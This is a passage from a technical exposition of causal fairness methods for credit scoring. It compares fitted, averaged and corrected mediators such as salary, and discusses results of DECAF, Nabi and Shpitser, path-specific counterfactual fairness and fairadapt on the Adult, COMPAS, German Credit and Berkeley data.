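Removing A → W is enough to close the salary path for a sequential predictor, but not for DECAF. If a bank trained an ordinary model on the resulting synthetic data, the model would learn that $1,000 of salary adds half a point. The 3 points would return when the bank applied the model to real applicants, whose salaries still contain the pay gap. Van Breugel and colleagues therefore judge a dataset by whether the best model trained on it is fair to real people, and they remove arrows into the outcome instead. In the loan example, they would cut W → Y by drawing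 a random salary for the outcome network. That salary is unrelated to experience, so a year of experience would be worth only its direct effect of 1 point. The sequential predictor keeps the full 2 points because the lender replaces each applicant's salary when predicting.

van Breugel and colleagues tested DECAF on Adult, a census dataset often used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They treated sex as the protected attribute, trained a classifier on each version of the data and measured the gap between its predictions for men and women.

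| Training data | AUC | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.81 | 18.0 |
| DECAF, no arrows removed | 0.78 | 19.8 |
| DECAF, direct discrimination removed | 0.77 | 5.4 |
| DECAF, chosen explanatory variables allowed | 0.77 | 3.9 |
| DECAF, statistical parity | 0.67 | 0.1 |

The middle settings removed most of the gap with little loss of AUC, while full parity reduced AUC substantially. This was a good result for 2021, but later generators produce much more realistic data.

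In *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) applied DECAF's rules to ten generators, using Adult and COMPAS. They scored how much the synthetic data differed from the real data on pairs of columns, from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (nothing in common). On Adult, DECAF's own generator scored 0.597, while one based on TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, scored 0.057. Removing arrows reduced the gap between groups in all four families of generators, so the technique doesn't depend on DECAF's architecture.

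Most of this reduction required no causal knowledge. With TabPFN on Adult, the parity setting lowered the AUC from 0.85 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing, and a classifier that guesses has little gap between groups whatever caused the original one. Golob and colleagues checked for this effect in a larger study of 11 datasets. They scrambled the outcomes in the synthetic data until the classifier lost as much AUC as it did when they removed arrows. With TabPFN, scrambling reduced the gap 98% as much as the parity setting did, and 82% as much as the setting that allows some paths. Scrambling did this well partly because the measure counts allowed differences as unfairness.

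Golob and colleagues also found evidence of the extrapolation problem that arises when a lender mixes observed and fitted values. Removing an arrow by giving a trained network a substitute value lowered AUC about 2.5 times as much per arrow as using generators that exclude the connection before training. They attribute the difference to combinations of inputs that were absent from the network's training data.

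Other recent work has extended the idea to synthetic data. *FairPFN* (2025) describes how to generate artificial people in causal order, then set the protected attribute's outgoing weights to zero and generate the same people again with the same noise. Each biased dataset then has a fair counterpart in which people keep their individual deviations, as they would with a corrected mediator. *FairCauseSyn* (2025) uses a language model to write the records and checks each batch against fairness and accuracy requirements.

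### Averaging over the mediator in curved models

The fitted salary is an average, and using it in place of individual salaries can give misleading predictions. Suppose the outcome is approval by a bank that requires a salary of at least $55,000. If the lender enters the fitted salary in the bank's rule, everyone with at least 14 years of experience gets a predicted 100% chance of approval, and everyone else gets zero. An applicant with 12 years of experience has a fitted salary of $51,000, so their predicted chance is zero. But salaries vary around the fitted value with a standard deviation of $4,000, so $55,000 is only one standard deviation above it, and about 16% of such salaries would qualify.

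The repair is to average the outcome model's predictions over the possible salaries:

Ŷ(z) = ∫ μ̄(w, z) q(w | z) dw

Here μ̄ is the outcome model with A averaged out, and q(w | z) is the distribution of salaries at experience z with A's contribution removed. In practice, the lender can add each residual from the salary model to the applicant's fitted salary, run the outcome model on each sum and average the predictions. If the outcome model is linear in salary, this gives the same prediction as plugging in Ŵ.

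The lender has to decide what the whole distribution of fair salaries looks like. The 16% figure comes from centring everyone's salary on 51, halfway between the typical salaries of women and men. The lender could instead mix the two real distributions with equal weights. About 4% of women and 40% of men with 12 years of experience earn at least 55, so the mixture gives 22%. This is higher than 16% because the mixture treats the pay gap as part of the natural spread of salaries, which puts more people far from the middle. A single regression of approval on sex and experience, with sex averaged out, also gives 22%. The corresponding formula in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* takes the mediator's distribution from one reference group, which would give 40% if that group were men. In the linear example, these choices shifted everyone's score by the same amount or not at all, but with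 a cut-off they move the chance of approval between 16% and 40%.

Modeling log salary can remove an interaction between sex and experience, but a milder version of the problem remains. If the outcome model takes salary in dollars, the lender has to convert the fitted logarithm back to dollars. When log salaries are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, the converted value is nearly 8% below the average salary.

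Economists call this mistake the "forbidden regression". It comes from careless use of *two-stage least squares*, a method for estimating the effect of one variable on another when unmeasured causes may influence both. The first stage predicts the explanatory variable, and the second regresses the outcome on the prediction. Imbens and Wooldridge (2007), in *Control Function and Related Methods*, explain that substituting fitted values works only if the model is linear in the variable they replace. An analyst can't expect the right coefficients after squaring the fitted values, using them in an interaction, or putting fitted probabilities into a probit model (a standard curve for yes-or-no outcomes). *Estimating cost-offsets of new medications* notes that substitution performs poorly with a nonlinear outcome equation even when the first stage is linear. Guides for practitioners, including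 *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025), still give this warning.

Economists who run the forbidden regression get wrong coefficients because they train the second stage on fitted values. The lender trains its outcome model on observed salaries, so its coefficients can be right, but if that model is nonlinear, plugging in the fitted salary will give wrong predictions.

### Training the second model on fitted values

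The lender could also train its outcome model on fitted salaries, as in two-stage least squares. That method can separate the effects because it requires an *instrument*, a variable that affects salary but affects repayment only through salary. Experience doesn't qualify, since it also affects repayment directly. As the salary example showed, the regression then can't separate the two effects. For any number k, the formula

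kŴ + (2 − 2k)Z

fits the data equally well, apart from a constant. The true value is k = 0.5, but the regression could just as well return k = 3, with each year of experience subtracting 4 points.

Every k gives the same predictions until the salary equation changes. If employers raise the reward for a year of experience from $2,000 to $2,500, a lender that updates its salary model should raise the value of a year from 2 points to 2.25. With k = 3, the lender would raise it to 3.5 instead. If the salary model were slightly curved, the coefficients could in principle be estimated separately, but the estimates would depend entirely on that curve.

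Training on fitted values has an advantage when the outcome is nonlinear in the mediator. In the approval example, the second model would directly estimate how often people with a fitted salary of 51 meet the bank's requirement, so the lender doesn't have to model the spread of salaries. The second model must still include sex, which is then averaged out to give an estimate of 22%. Without sex, the estimate would be about 34%, because most people with that much experience are men.

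Researchers face the same choice with *concept bottleneck models*, which predict human-readable features of an image, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then use only those features to predict a label, such as the species. "Independent" training fits the second model to the true features, and "sequential" training fits it to the predicted ones. Despite its name, the fair sequential predictor uses independent training. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes independent training as more faithful to the meaning of the features but usually less accurate, because the second model learns from true features and then receives predicted ones in use.

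The loss of accuracy may be small. In the experiments in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the average error in grading arthritis from knee X-rays was 0.435 with independent training and 0.418 with sequential training. For identifying birds, the error rates were 24.0% with independent training and 24.3% with sequential training. These researchers want the most accurate label, but the lender also wants the correct effect of salary. That favours training on observed salaries and, when the outcome is not linear in salary, averaging the predictions over the possible salaries.

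A third option is to train both models together to minimise the error in the final prediction. The lender should avoid this, because the "fitted salary" could then become whatever number best predicts repayment, and nobody could check it against real salaries.

### Errors carried from the first model to the second

Any error in the salary model affects the final predictions in proportion to the effect of salary on repayment. If the lender overestimates the reward for a year of experience by $200, each year adds 0.1 points too much, and the predicted gap between two applicants with a 10-year difference in experience is one point too large. When the lender fits both linear models to the same borrowers, the two steps add no error because their predictions are identical to those of the single regression. When the salary model comes from a separate survey, the survey's sampling error and any bias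 add to the error in the predictions.

Training the second model on fitted values causes a further problem because those values are estimates. *Dual Instrumental Variable Regression* (2019) notes that two-stage methods give the right answer with unlimited data, but that errors in the first stage bias the second in finite samples. A flexible network can make this worse by memorising the salaries it was trained on, so that the fitted values for past borrowers are closer to their real salaries than the predictions for new applicants will be. The lender can prevent this by predicting each borrower's salary with a model trained on other borrowers. In their COMPAS study, Edström and colleagues similarly divided the data into five parts and predicted the outcomes in each part with a network trained on the other four.

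The second model's standard errors are too small if they are calculated as though the fitted salaries were known exactly. Imbens and Wooldridge recommend using the bootstrap for two-step methods and repeating both steps in every resample. A lender that combines a survey with its own records would have to resample both datasets.

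## Using the fitted mediator or correcting the observed one

The fitted salary is the same for everyone with the same experience. Two women with 12 years of experience might earn $44,000 and $56,000, and the sequential predictor gives both a score of 46.5, although the second will find the same loan much easier to repay. In removing the $6,000 pay gap between men and women, the lender also discards the $12,000 difference between these two women, which has nothing to do with their sex.

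A lender can drop a mediator on a disallowed path, constrain the coefficients so that its influence cancels out, average over the values it might have had, or correct its observed value. Of these four methods, only correction keeps the information specific to the person.

### Dropping the mediator or cancelling its influence

In the linear salary example, dropping salary reduces accuracy no more than replacing it with a fitted value. But if the lender also uses savings, the pay gap still affects the score through them.

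Kilbertus and colleagues keep both variables and constrain their coefficients. The lender imagines setting everyone's salary to some value w by hand, writes the score in terms of w and whatever else varies, and chooses coefficients that make w drop out. Take a score that uses only salary and savings, λ₁W + λ₂L, where savings follow L = 0.4W + noise. With salary set to w, the score is

(λ₁ + 0.4λ₂)w + λ₂ × noise

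The first term vanishes if λ₁ = −0.4λ₂, which turns the score into λ₂(L − 0.4W). The lender can then choose λ₂ to fit the data. People get a higher score if they save more than others on the same salary, but the salary itself has no effect. If the lender uses no variable that salary affects, the constraint becomes λ₁ = 0, and cancelling the first term is the same as dropping salary from the score.

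A lender might try to estimate the 0.4 by regressing savings on salary. Kilbertus and colleagues warn that this gives the wrong answer if the protected attribute affects both. Suppose women save $1,000 more than men on the same salary. The regression then gives a coefficient of about 0.36, and a little of the salary's influence stays in the score. Kilbertus and colleagues ran no experiments, so they give no evidence on how much this matters in real data.

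They also consider a predictor that should keep the influence of a resolving variable, such as experience, and remove the rest of A's influence. If the predictor has no access to the applicant's sex, their method can only set the coefficient on salary to zero, which also removes the effect of experience on salary. If it does have access, the lender can give sex a coefficient that offsets the pay gap. The score in the salary example is then

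λ₁(W + 6A) + λ₂Z

where λ₂ is now the coefficient on experience. The formula adds $6,000 to each woman's salary and otherwise leaves salaries as they are, so the difference between the two women survives. Kilbertus and colleagues mention this case only briefly, but the term in brackets is already a corrected mediator.

### Averaging over the mediator

Nabi and Shpitser fit the models of the mediator and the outcome by maximum likelihood, subject to the constraint that the effect along the disallowed paths stays within narrow limits. The resulting models describe a hypothetical fair world as close as possible to the real one. New applicants come from the real world, so the model of the fair world doesn't describe their salaries. Nabi and Shpitser therefore ignore an applicant's salary and average the prediction over the salaries that people with the same permitted inputs might have in the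 fair world.

For a linear model, averaging over salaries is the same as plugging in their mean, so this looks like another way to use a fitted salary. The results differ because Nabi and Shpitser impose the constraint while fitting the models, whereas the sequential predictor estimates the real pay gap first and deletes it afterwards. If the lender allowed no disallowed effect at all in the salary example, the constrained fit would give

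Ŷ = 18 + 2.5Z

instead of 22.5 + 2Z. Once the lender has averaged over salary, the constraint only requires that sex make no difference to repayment among people with the same experience. The best-fitting model of that kind is a regression on experience alone, so experience becomes a proxy for sex again. Grabowicz and colleagues object to path-specific methods on these grounds. Such methods close the disallowed paths but put no limit on what passes through the allowed ones.

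### Correcting the mediator

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* proposes removing only the unfair part of the observed value. For the salary example, with sex averaged out, the lender would:

1. Use the salary model to predict what someone of the applicant's sex and experience typically earns, and subtract this from the actual salary. The difference is the applicant's noise term, U.
2. Calculate the fitted salary, Ŵ, as before.
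3. Add U to the fitted salary and enter the sum in the outcome model.

The woman from the earlier example has 12 years of experience and earns 52. Women with her experience typically earn 48, so U is 4. Her fitted salary is 51, which gives a score of 46.5. Using her corrected salary of 55 raises the score to 9 + 0.5 × 55 + 12 = 48.5. The man who earns 58 also has a U of 4, so he gets the same corrected salary and score.

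The three steps reduce to one formula:

corrected salary = W + 6(A − 0.5)

The correction adds $3,000 to every woman's salary and subtracts $3,000 from every man's. The lender therefore needs the salary model only to estimate the pay gap, not to predict individual salaries well. This avoids the main limitation of fitted mediators. If employers ignored experience, everyone would have the same fitted salary, but corrected salaries would still vary within each sex as much as real ones do. In the main example, the lender still has to include experience when it estimates the gap. Otherwise, the regression would find a gap of $10,000, and the correction would also remove the $4,000 that comes from men's two extra years of experience.

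*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* explains the method with a baseline value of A. If the baseline is a man, the woman's corrected salary is 58 and her score is 51. The lender can get the same score by subtracting her path-specific effect of −5 from the unconstrained prediction of 46. Chiappa and Isaac point out that this shortcut works only for linear models.

Grabowicz and colleagues replace the baseline with an average over the protected attribute and call the result a "counterfactual mixture". Their objection to baselines applies to the linear example they discuss but not to every use of the method. In an experiment with the Berkeley admissions data, *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* averages over both sexes because neither is a suitable baseline.

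Correcting one variable also means adjusting the variables that depend on it. Suppose the woman has savings of 22, and savings follow the equation above. Someone with her salary of 52 typically has savings of 20.8, so she is slightly thriftier than average. The correction raised her salary by 3, so her corrected savings are 22 + 0.4 × 3 = 23.2. If the lender regenerated her savings from the fitted salary, as a sequential predictor does, they would be 20.4. In the outcome model with savings, her score is 48.8 with the corrected values and 46.5 with the fitted ones. Her salary accounts for 2 points of the 2.3-point difference, and her thrift accounts for the other 0.3.

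Chiappa and Isaac give a general rule for the outcome model's inputs. The model should use observed values for variables that A doesn't influence, or influences only fairly, and corrected values for variables that A influences unfairly, even in part.

### The difference in error

A correction improves accuracy by an amount that is easy to calculate in a linear model. Let θ be the total effect of the mediator on the outcome, here 0.5. The corrected prediction, Ŷᶜ, differs from the sequential prediction, Ŷ, only by the applicant's own deviation:

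Ŷᶜ − Ŷ = θU

so

Y − Ŷ = (Y − Ŷᶜ) + θU

The lender squares both sides and takes the average. The term that multiplies the two parts on the right averages zero, because U is independent of A and of the noise in the outcome. This leaves

E[(Y − Ŷ)²] = E[(Y − Ŷᶜ)²] + θ² Var(U)

With a noise variance of 16, the last term is 0.25 × 16 = 4. It would be zero if the permitted inputs predicted salary perfectly.

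Grabowicz and colleagues give this formula in their 2022 and 2023 papers, but with (θU)² in place of θ² Var(U). They left out the expectation, so the printed formula gives a different answer for each applicant. It happens to give the right answer for the woman who earns 4 more than is typical. Their example also has a second mediator that, like savings, is downstream of the first, and the formula omits the noise in that second mediator. If savings have a noise standard deviation of 1.6, the missing term is 0.25² × 1.6² = 0.16, so the full difference in the savings example is 4.16.

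The comparison so far uses recorded repayment scores, which contain the effects the lender wants to remove. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) argue in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* for measuring accuracy on unbiased data instead. They describe a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome, and show that the usual conflict between fairness and accuracy disappears there. The idea of this world comes from earlier work by Bothmann and others, which also covers cases where some paths are allowed.

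The table applies this idea to the salary example. A fair score here is the one a person would have if employers and loan officers treated everyone halfway between how they now treat men and women, and each person kept their own deviation from typical pay. The errors are mean squared errors and exclude the noise in repayment that no method can predict.

| Method | Woman's score | Man's score | Error on recorded scores | Error on fair scores |
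|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 46 | 51 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Constrained fit, averaged over salary | 48 | 48 | 9 | 5.25 |
| Fitted salary | 46.5 | 46.5 | 10.25 | 4 |
| Corrected salary | 48.5 | 48.5 | 6.25 | 0 |

The unconstrained model does best on recorded scores, and the fitted salary does worst. On fair scores, the fitted salary beats the unconstrained model, and the corrected salary has no avoidable error. That last result depends on people keeping their deviations in a fair world, so a critic who rejects this assumption won't accept the last column as evidence for the correction.

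The derivative requirements of Edström and colleagues, SPD and PPD, don't determine whether to use the fitted or the corrected salary. In the linear example, both salaries satisfy these requirements if we count U as background noise.

### Keeping a person's rank

Adding back the noise term works well when salaries vary equally among men and women. Suppose instead that the standard deviation at a given level of experience is $4,000 for men, as before, but only $2,000 for women. A woman who earns $52,000 is then two standard deviations above the typical $48,000 and earns more than about 98% of comparable women. With men as the baseline, adding $6,000 raises her salary to $58,000, which is more than only about 84% of comparable men earn.

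*Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) preserves a person's rank instead of the distance from the average. The fairadapt software, which Plečko and Bareinboim later used on the COMPAS data, works this way. It would raise her salary to 62, which would put a man ahead of 98% of comparable men.

The difference matters to a lender with a cut-off. If the lender required a salary of at least $60,000, about 7% of men with 12 years of experience would qualify. With $6,000 added to each woman's salary, only about 0.1% of comparable women would qualify, because their corrected salaries are still bunched around $54,000. If the lender matches ranks instead, the same share of men and women qualifies.

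Plečko and Meinshausen illustrate the procedure with a loan application in which sex affects both education and salary. A woman who is better educated than 60% of women is assigned an education level higher than that of 60% of men. The software then finds her salary's rank among women with her actual education and assigns her the salary with the same rank among men with her adjusted education. It estimates these ranks with quantile regression forests, a machine-learning method that predicts a whole distribution instead of an average. It leaves resolving variables unchanged.

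The software adapts the training data as well as the inputs for new applicants, and it has to adapt the outcomes too. Suppose that the lender corrected past borrowers' salaries to the male baseline but trained on their recorded repayment scores. Women's recorded scores would still be 5 points too low, and the regression would use experience to explain part of the shortfall. It would give

Ŷ = 3 + 0.5 × corrected salary + 1.5Z

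with an extra half-point for each year of experience. The average gap between men and women would be 5 points instead of the 4 that the lender accepts. Plečko and Meinshausen noticed this problem in an example where a resolving variable has no effect on the outcome but still gets a non-zero coefficient. If the lender adapts the outcomes as well, the coefficient on experience returns to 1. The constrained score of Kilbertus and colleagues has the same problem when the lender fits its remaining coefficients to recorded outcomes.

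Matching ranks is harder when a variable has only a few values. Suppose 40% of men with a certain amount of experience have been promoted, but only 20% of comparable women. The unpromoted women all have the same value, so they cannot be ranked. Plečko and Meinshausen assign the adapted value at random. An unpromoted woman counts as promoted with probability 0.25, which brings the women's share to 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 40%. Two identical applicants could then get different scores. The lender could prevent this by averaging each applicant's score over the possible draws, but this would treat all the unpromoted women alike, much as a fitted value would.

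### Whether discarding the information is necessary

Nabi and Shpitser acknowledge that their method ignores known facts about an applicant and call this "unavoidable". An accurate predictor uses information as effectively as possible, which makes it discriminate in an unfair world. They would like to convert each applicant into the person they would be in the fair world, but they see no unique way to do this, so they average over the possibilities.

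*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* also treats the observed mediator, and any variable that depends on it, as partly unfair, but it removes only the unfair part. In a linear model, one can calculate the unfair part of the salary, subtract it and keep the rest.

This reply is convincing only if the applicant's deviation would be the same in the fair world. In the example with unequal spreads, the woman would earn $58,000 as a man and score 51 if she kept the $4,000 by which she exceeds typical pay for women. If she kept her rank instead, she would earn $62,000 and score 53. If her deviation were pure luck, and her luck as a man would be independent of it, the best guess would be the men's typical salary of $54,000, which gives a score of 49. More data would not show which assumption is right, because no dataset records what the same person earns both as a woman and as a man.

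Plečko and Meinshausen acknowledge that nobody can test their assumption about ranks, even in principle, but they give several reasons to find it sensible. It changes the data as little as possible in the sense of optimal transport, which looks for the smallest total change that turns one distribution into another. It also keeps people in order, so a woman who earns more than another with the same background still earns more after the adjustment. Finally, they consider it hard to argue that it would be fair for very successful people to lose their high rank.

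They also show that if the assumption is wrong, the distribution of predictions still doesn't depend on sex for given values of the resolving variables, so the method treats the groups fairly even if it gets individuals wrong. A lender that cares mainly about groups can therefore use the correction without settling what each woman would have earned as a man. But the lender can't honestly tell an applicant that her score is the one she would have received without discrimination.

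Nabi and Shpitser are right that the data don't determine a unique fair version of each person, but that doesn't make averaging neutral. Averaging gives everyone the score that would be right if their deviation from the predicted salary were pure luck, and few people would accept that salaries arise this way. Some of the deviation presumably reflects skill or effort, and the lender has reason to keep that part.

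### When the noise term hides the protected attribute

The correction depends on an accurate salary model, because the model's errors end up in the noise term and go back into the prediction. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* shows this with simulated data in which the mediator contains a non-linear term that the fitted model lacks. The estimated noise absorbs the missing term, and the distribution of that noise then differs between the groups.

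The same thing happens if employers give women smaller rises. Suppose men earn 30 + 2Z on average and women 30 + 1.4Z, as in an earlier example, but the lender fits a model with the same gap at every level of experience. With the same applicants as before, least squares gives 33 + 1.7Z for men and 27.6 + 1.7Z for women. The table shows the result for people with 12 years of experience who earn exactly the average for their sex at that level.

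| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Actual salary | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| Salary predicted by the model | 48.0 | 53.4 |
| Estimated noise | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| Fitted salary | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Corrected salary | 49.5 | 51.3 |

A quarter of the $7,200 pay gap remains after the correction, and the man scores 0.9 points higher than the woman. At 6 years of experience, the woman's corrected salary is instead $1,800 higher than the man's. The fitted salary has the wrong slope for both groups, but it reveals no more about a person's sex than their experience already does.

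*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* gives each affected variable a hidden noise variable, which a neural network estimates from the applicant's data. Training penalizes differences between the noise distributions for men and women. To make a prediction, the method draws many possible noise values for the applicant, calculates a corrected mediator from each one and averages the resulting predictions. It can therefore handle categorical variables, for which one can't recover the noise exactly.

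The penalty would not detect the problem in the table. It compares the noise of all women with the noise of all men, but men's estimated noise rises with experience while women's falls. If experience is normally distributed within each sex, the two overall noise distributions are identical, yet at 12 years of experience the woman's noise is lower than the man's. A lender would have to compare men and women at each level of experience, which requires more data. In this example the lender could also add an interaction to the salary model, but real misfits are less obvious.

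### Results on real data

The best-known comparison uses the Adult census data on the incomes of 48,842 people. Nabi and Shpitser disallowed the direct effect of sex and every path from sex through marital status. Education, occupation, work class and weekly hours are downstream of marital status in their causal diagram, so they averaged over these variables as well. This left only sex, age and nationality as predictors.

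In the unconstrained model, the disallowed effect multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16. Nabi and Shpitser restricted this figure to between 0.95 and 1.05, where 1 means no effect, and accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. Roughly three quarters of the people in the Adult dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a classifier that always predicts a low income is about as accurate.

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* reports results for the same variables and disallowed paths. Training applied no penalty on the noise for the first 5,000 steps and a heavy one afterwards. The table's last column measures how much the noise in marital status differs between men and women, where zero means no difference.

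| Training steps | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, corrected | Difference in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.9% | 81.7% | 610.9 |
| 8,000 | 82.9% | 80.2% | 6.7 |
| 15,000 | 82.7% | 79.4% | 3.0 |
| 20,000 | 80.6% | 74.0% | 3.2 |

The noise still depended heavily on sex when accuracy was 81.7%, so that figure is not the accuracy of a fair predictor. After the penalty took effect, the correction lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, compared with 10 for averaging. With further training, accuracy fell to the level of a trivial classifier, while the noise became no more independent of sex. The unconstrained predictions also got worse, so the penalty had probably damaged the whole model. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* leaves open whether this particular penalty is the cause. Correcting only women's data gave accuracies of 80.1%, 80.9% and 76.4% at the last three stages.

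Nabi and Shpitser used linear and logistic regression, while the study that corrected the observed mediator used neural networks. But the unconstrained models were about equally accurate, so most of the difference in accuracy between the constrained models probably comes from keeping information about individuals. Users of the correction also have to choose when to stop training, and a bad choice can lose more accuracy than the correction saves.

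Nabi and Shpitser's results on COMPAS support the same explanation. They disallowed only the direct effect of race and allowed the path through prior convictions, so the predictor could use each defendant's actual record. Accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%, whereas simply leaving race out reduced it to 64.0%. Their method loses much accuracy only when it has to average over informative variables.

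On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the correction barely reduced accuracy. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* disallowed the direct effect of sex and the path through savings, housing and the status of the applicant's checking account. Accuracy on the 300 test cases was 76.3% without the correction and 76.0% with it after 4,000 steps, a difference of one applicant, and the two were equal after 8,000 steps. A test this small can't rule out a loss of a percentage point or two. The result also shows little about how well the correction removes a strong effect, because the estimated noise was similar for men and women from the start.

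The Berkeley experiment had a known right answer. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* altered the records of 4,526 applicants so that admissions directly favoured men, and then tried to remove this effect. A model that used sex and department was right 71.6% of the time, and the target, a model that used only department, was right 67.9% of the time. The new method reached 67.1%. It lost 0.8 points because it passed department choice through the hidden noise variable and back, even though department choice needed no correction. The loss is small, but a lender would incur it for every mediator it handled this way.

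These experiments date from 2018, and current models would probably do better on all three datasets. More recently, Leininger and colleagues compared fairadapt with "residual-based warping", which adjusts variables using the residuals from fitted models. Both methods approximated the fair world well in simulations where it was known.

Nobody can observe the fair world for real data, so they tested the methods indirectly, by training models under increasingly strict fairness constraints and checking whether performance fell. Performance should fall on biased data, because the constraints conflict with patterns in the data, but not on successfully adapted data, where the constraints have little left to remove. Both methods passed this test on American mortgage applications. The test shows that the adapted data no longer contain differences between the groups, but it can't show that each applicant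 received the right adjusted values, because many different adjustments would remove those differences equally well.

### Choosing between them

A corrected salary changes when an applicant's real salary changes, but a fitted salary doesn't. If the man who earns 58 took a job that paid 28, his corrected score would drop by 15 points, but his sequential score would stay at 46.5 because he would still have 12 years of experience. A lender that wants to know whether someone can afford a loan would find it hard to accept a score that doesn't reflect such a pay cut.

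Applicants would disagree about which method is better. The average score is the same under both, but people who earn less than is typical for their sex and experience score higher with a fitted salary. With a corrected salary, the woman who earns $44,000 would score 44.5, 2 points less than with a fitted one, and the woman who earns $56,000 would score 50.5.

The law may determine which method a lender can use, because correcting an observed salary openly uses each applicant's sex. Under rules like the American ones on consumer credit, this is much harder to defend than a formula that contains only experience. A lender that can't use sex when it makes a decision can only use a fitted salary or leave salary out.

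Where the law allows a correction, the lender could also add back only half of each applicant's deviation. The woman who earns 52 would then have an adjusted salary of 53 and a score of 47.5. In the linear example, the extra error compared with a full correction would be 1 instead of 4, because it is proportional to the square of the share of the deviation that the lender discards. If the salary model were wrong in the way described above, the resulting gap at 12 years of experience would be halved to 0.45 points.

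## Hidden causes, tainted inputs and wrong causal diagrams

A sequential predictor can work as intended and still give men a higher average score than women. In the salary example, the gap falls from 9 points to 4. The remaining 4 points come from the men's extra experience, which the lender allowed as an input. But the lender can't tell from its regressions why the men have more experience, and the reason may change what the lender should do.

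### The gap that remains

SPD applies only to directed paths, so it doesn't cover correlation that a shared background cause creates between the attribute and a permitted input. A predictor can therefore satisfy SPD while its scores vary with the attribute. This happens in the product example from Edström and colleagues, where a hidden variable affects both A and Z. With every coefficient equal to 1, the sequential predictor is Ŷ = Z², and its average among people with a given A is 1.5 + A²/4, which rises from 1.5 at A = 0 to 2.5 at A = 2.

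Shared causes are unlikely for sex, which is settled at conception. A difference in experience between men and women must arise later in life, or because male and female loan applicants differ in other ways. Shared causes are more plausible for race. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of birthplace, which historical segregation may have linked to race.

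Researchers disagree about whether a predictor should remove this part of a gap. Edström and colleagues leave it in. Plečko and Bareinboim let the user decide whether a spurious effect, like a direct or indirect one, counts as a business necessity, and the predictor must remove any effect that doesn't. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, treat spurious effects as part of indirect discrimination, because factors related to the protected attribute can act as proxies for it.

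Leaving the gap in place is easiest to defend when the shared cause is harmless. If one region happens to have both an older workforce and more members of one ethnic group, a lender that counts experience isn't passing on anyone's discrimination. The gap is much harder to defend when the shared cause is segregation, because the scores then reflect the effects of an injustice even though the diagram has no arrow leading out of race.

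In Rho and colleagues' audit of COMPAS, African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than other defendants to get a score above 5 out of 10. Rho and colleagues inferred a causal diagram from the data and some background assumptions, and it contained no directed path from race to the score. The whole gap was therefore spurious, with a 95% interval of 23 to 28 points. Under that diagram, the scores already satisfy SPD for race because race has no causal effect on them. Rho and colleagues nevertheless regard the spurious effect as evidence of racial bias.

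Other researchers assumed different diagrams for COMPAS and found directed effects, so whether COMPAS breaks a path-based rule on race depends on the diagram assumed. Nabi and Shpitser estimated that changing a defendant's race from Caucasian to African-American would multiply the odds of a high-risk prediction by 2.1 through the direct path alone. Plečko and Bareinboim found effects both along the direct path and through the mediators.

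### Permitted inputs that discrimination has affected

Suppose women have two years less experience because employers turned them away early in their careers. Experience is then a mediator on a disallowed path, and the 4 remaining points are as unfair as the pay gap. The lender's records would be the same as before, so no regression on them could reveal the problem.

If the lender learns of it from some other source, it could replace each applicant's experience with a fitted value, as it did with salary. But it has no other permitted input to predict experience from, so everyone would get the average of 9 years and a score of 40.5. It could also correct the observed figure by adding a year for women and subtracting a year for men, which requires knowing each applicant's sex. The table shows the scores of a woman and a man who each have 12 years of experience. Salary is always a fitted value,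 calculated from whichever experience figure the lender uses.

| Treatment of experience | Woman | Man | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted as observed | 46.5 | 46.5 | 4 |
| Corrected for one year lost to discrimination | 47.5 | 45.5 | 2 |
| Corrected for two years lost to discrimination | 48.5 | 44.5 | 0 |
| Replaced with a fitted value | 40.5 | 40.5 | 0 |

The woman's score varies by 8 points across the rows, although the data and both fitted equations stay the same. In practice the reasons for the missing years would be mixed. Some women may have met hostile employers, some may have taken time off to have children, and some may have preferred to work less. Nabi and Shpitser would not let a construction firm penalise women for childbearing, and a lender that agreed with them would have to estimate how much of the shortfall childbearing explains.

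Criminal records have the same problem. Rahmattalabi (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, points out that discrimination in stops and arrests adds to a person's criminal history, which raises the chance of later charges even if everyone at the later stages acts fairly. Prior offences, which Edström and colleagues permit, may therefore be as tainted as experience. Rahmattalabi advises specifying the moment from which one measures discrimination. A lender that measures it from the loan application onward takes both salary and experience as given, while one that measures it from the applicant's first job has to question both.

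A lender that removes the pay gap but accepts the missing years needs some reason for treating them differently. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) discusses the distinction between corrective justice, which concerns what a wrongdoer owes the victim, and distributive justice, which concerns how to share out goods such as loans. The lender didn't wrong these women, so the corrective argument applies to the employers, for the pay gap as much as for the missing years. Saying that a lender has no duty to make up for what employers did years ago therefore doesn't justify the different treatment. The available evidence may be a reason, because the lender can estimate unequal pay for equal experience from its own records but would need outside research to explain the missing years.

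### Reversing one arrow

The lender also assumed that experience affects salary. It could be the other way round, if badly paid people leave work sooner. The same data would then give the equations

W = 50 − 10A + noise

Z = −2.5 + 0.25W + 0.5A + noise

The pay gap is now $10,000, because experience no longer explains any of it. Among people with the same salary, women have half a year more experience than men. If all the noise is normally distributed, this diagram fits the data exactly as well as the original one, no matter how many borrowers the lender has.

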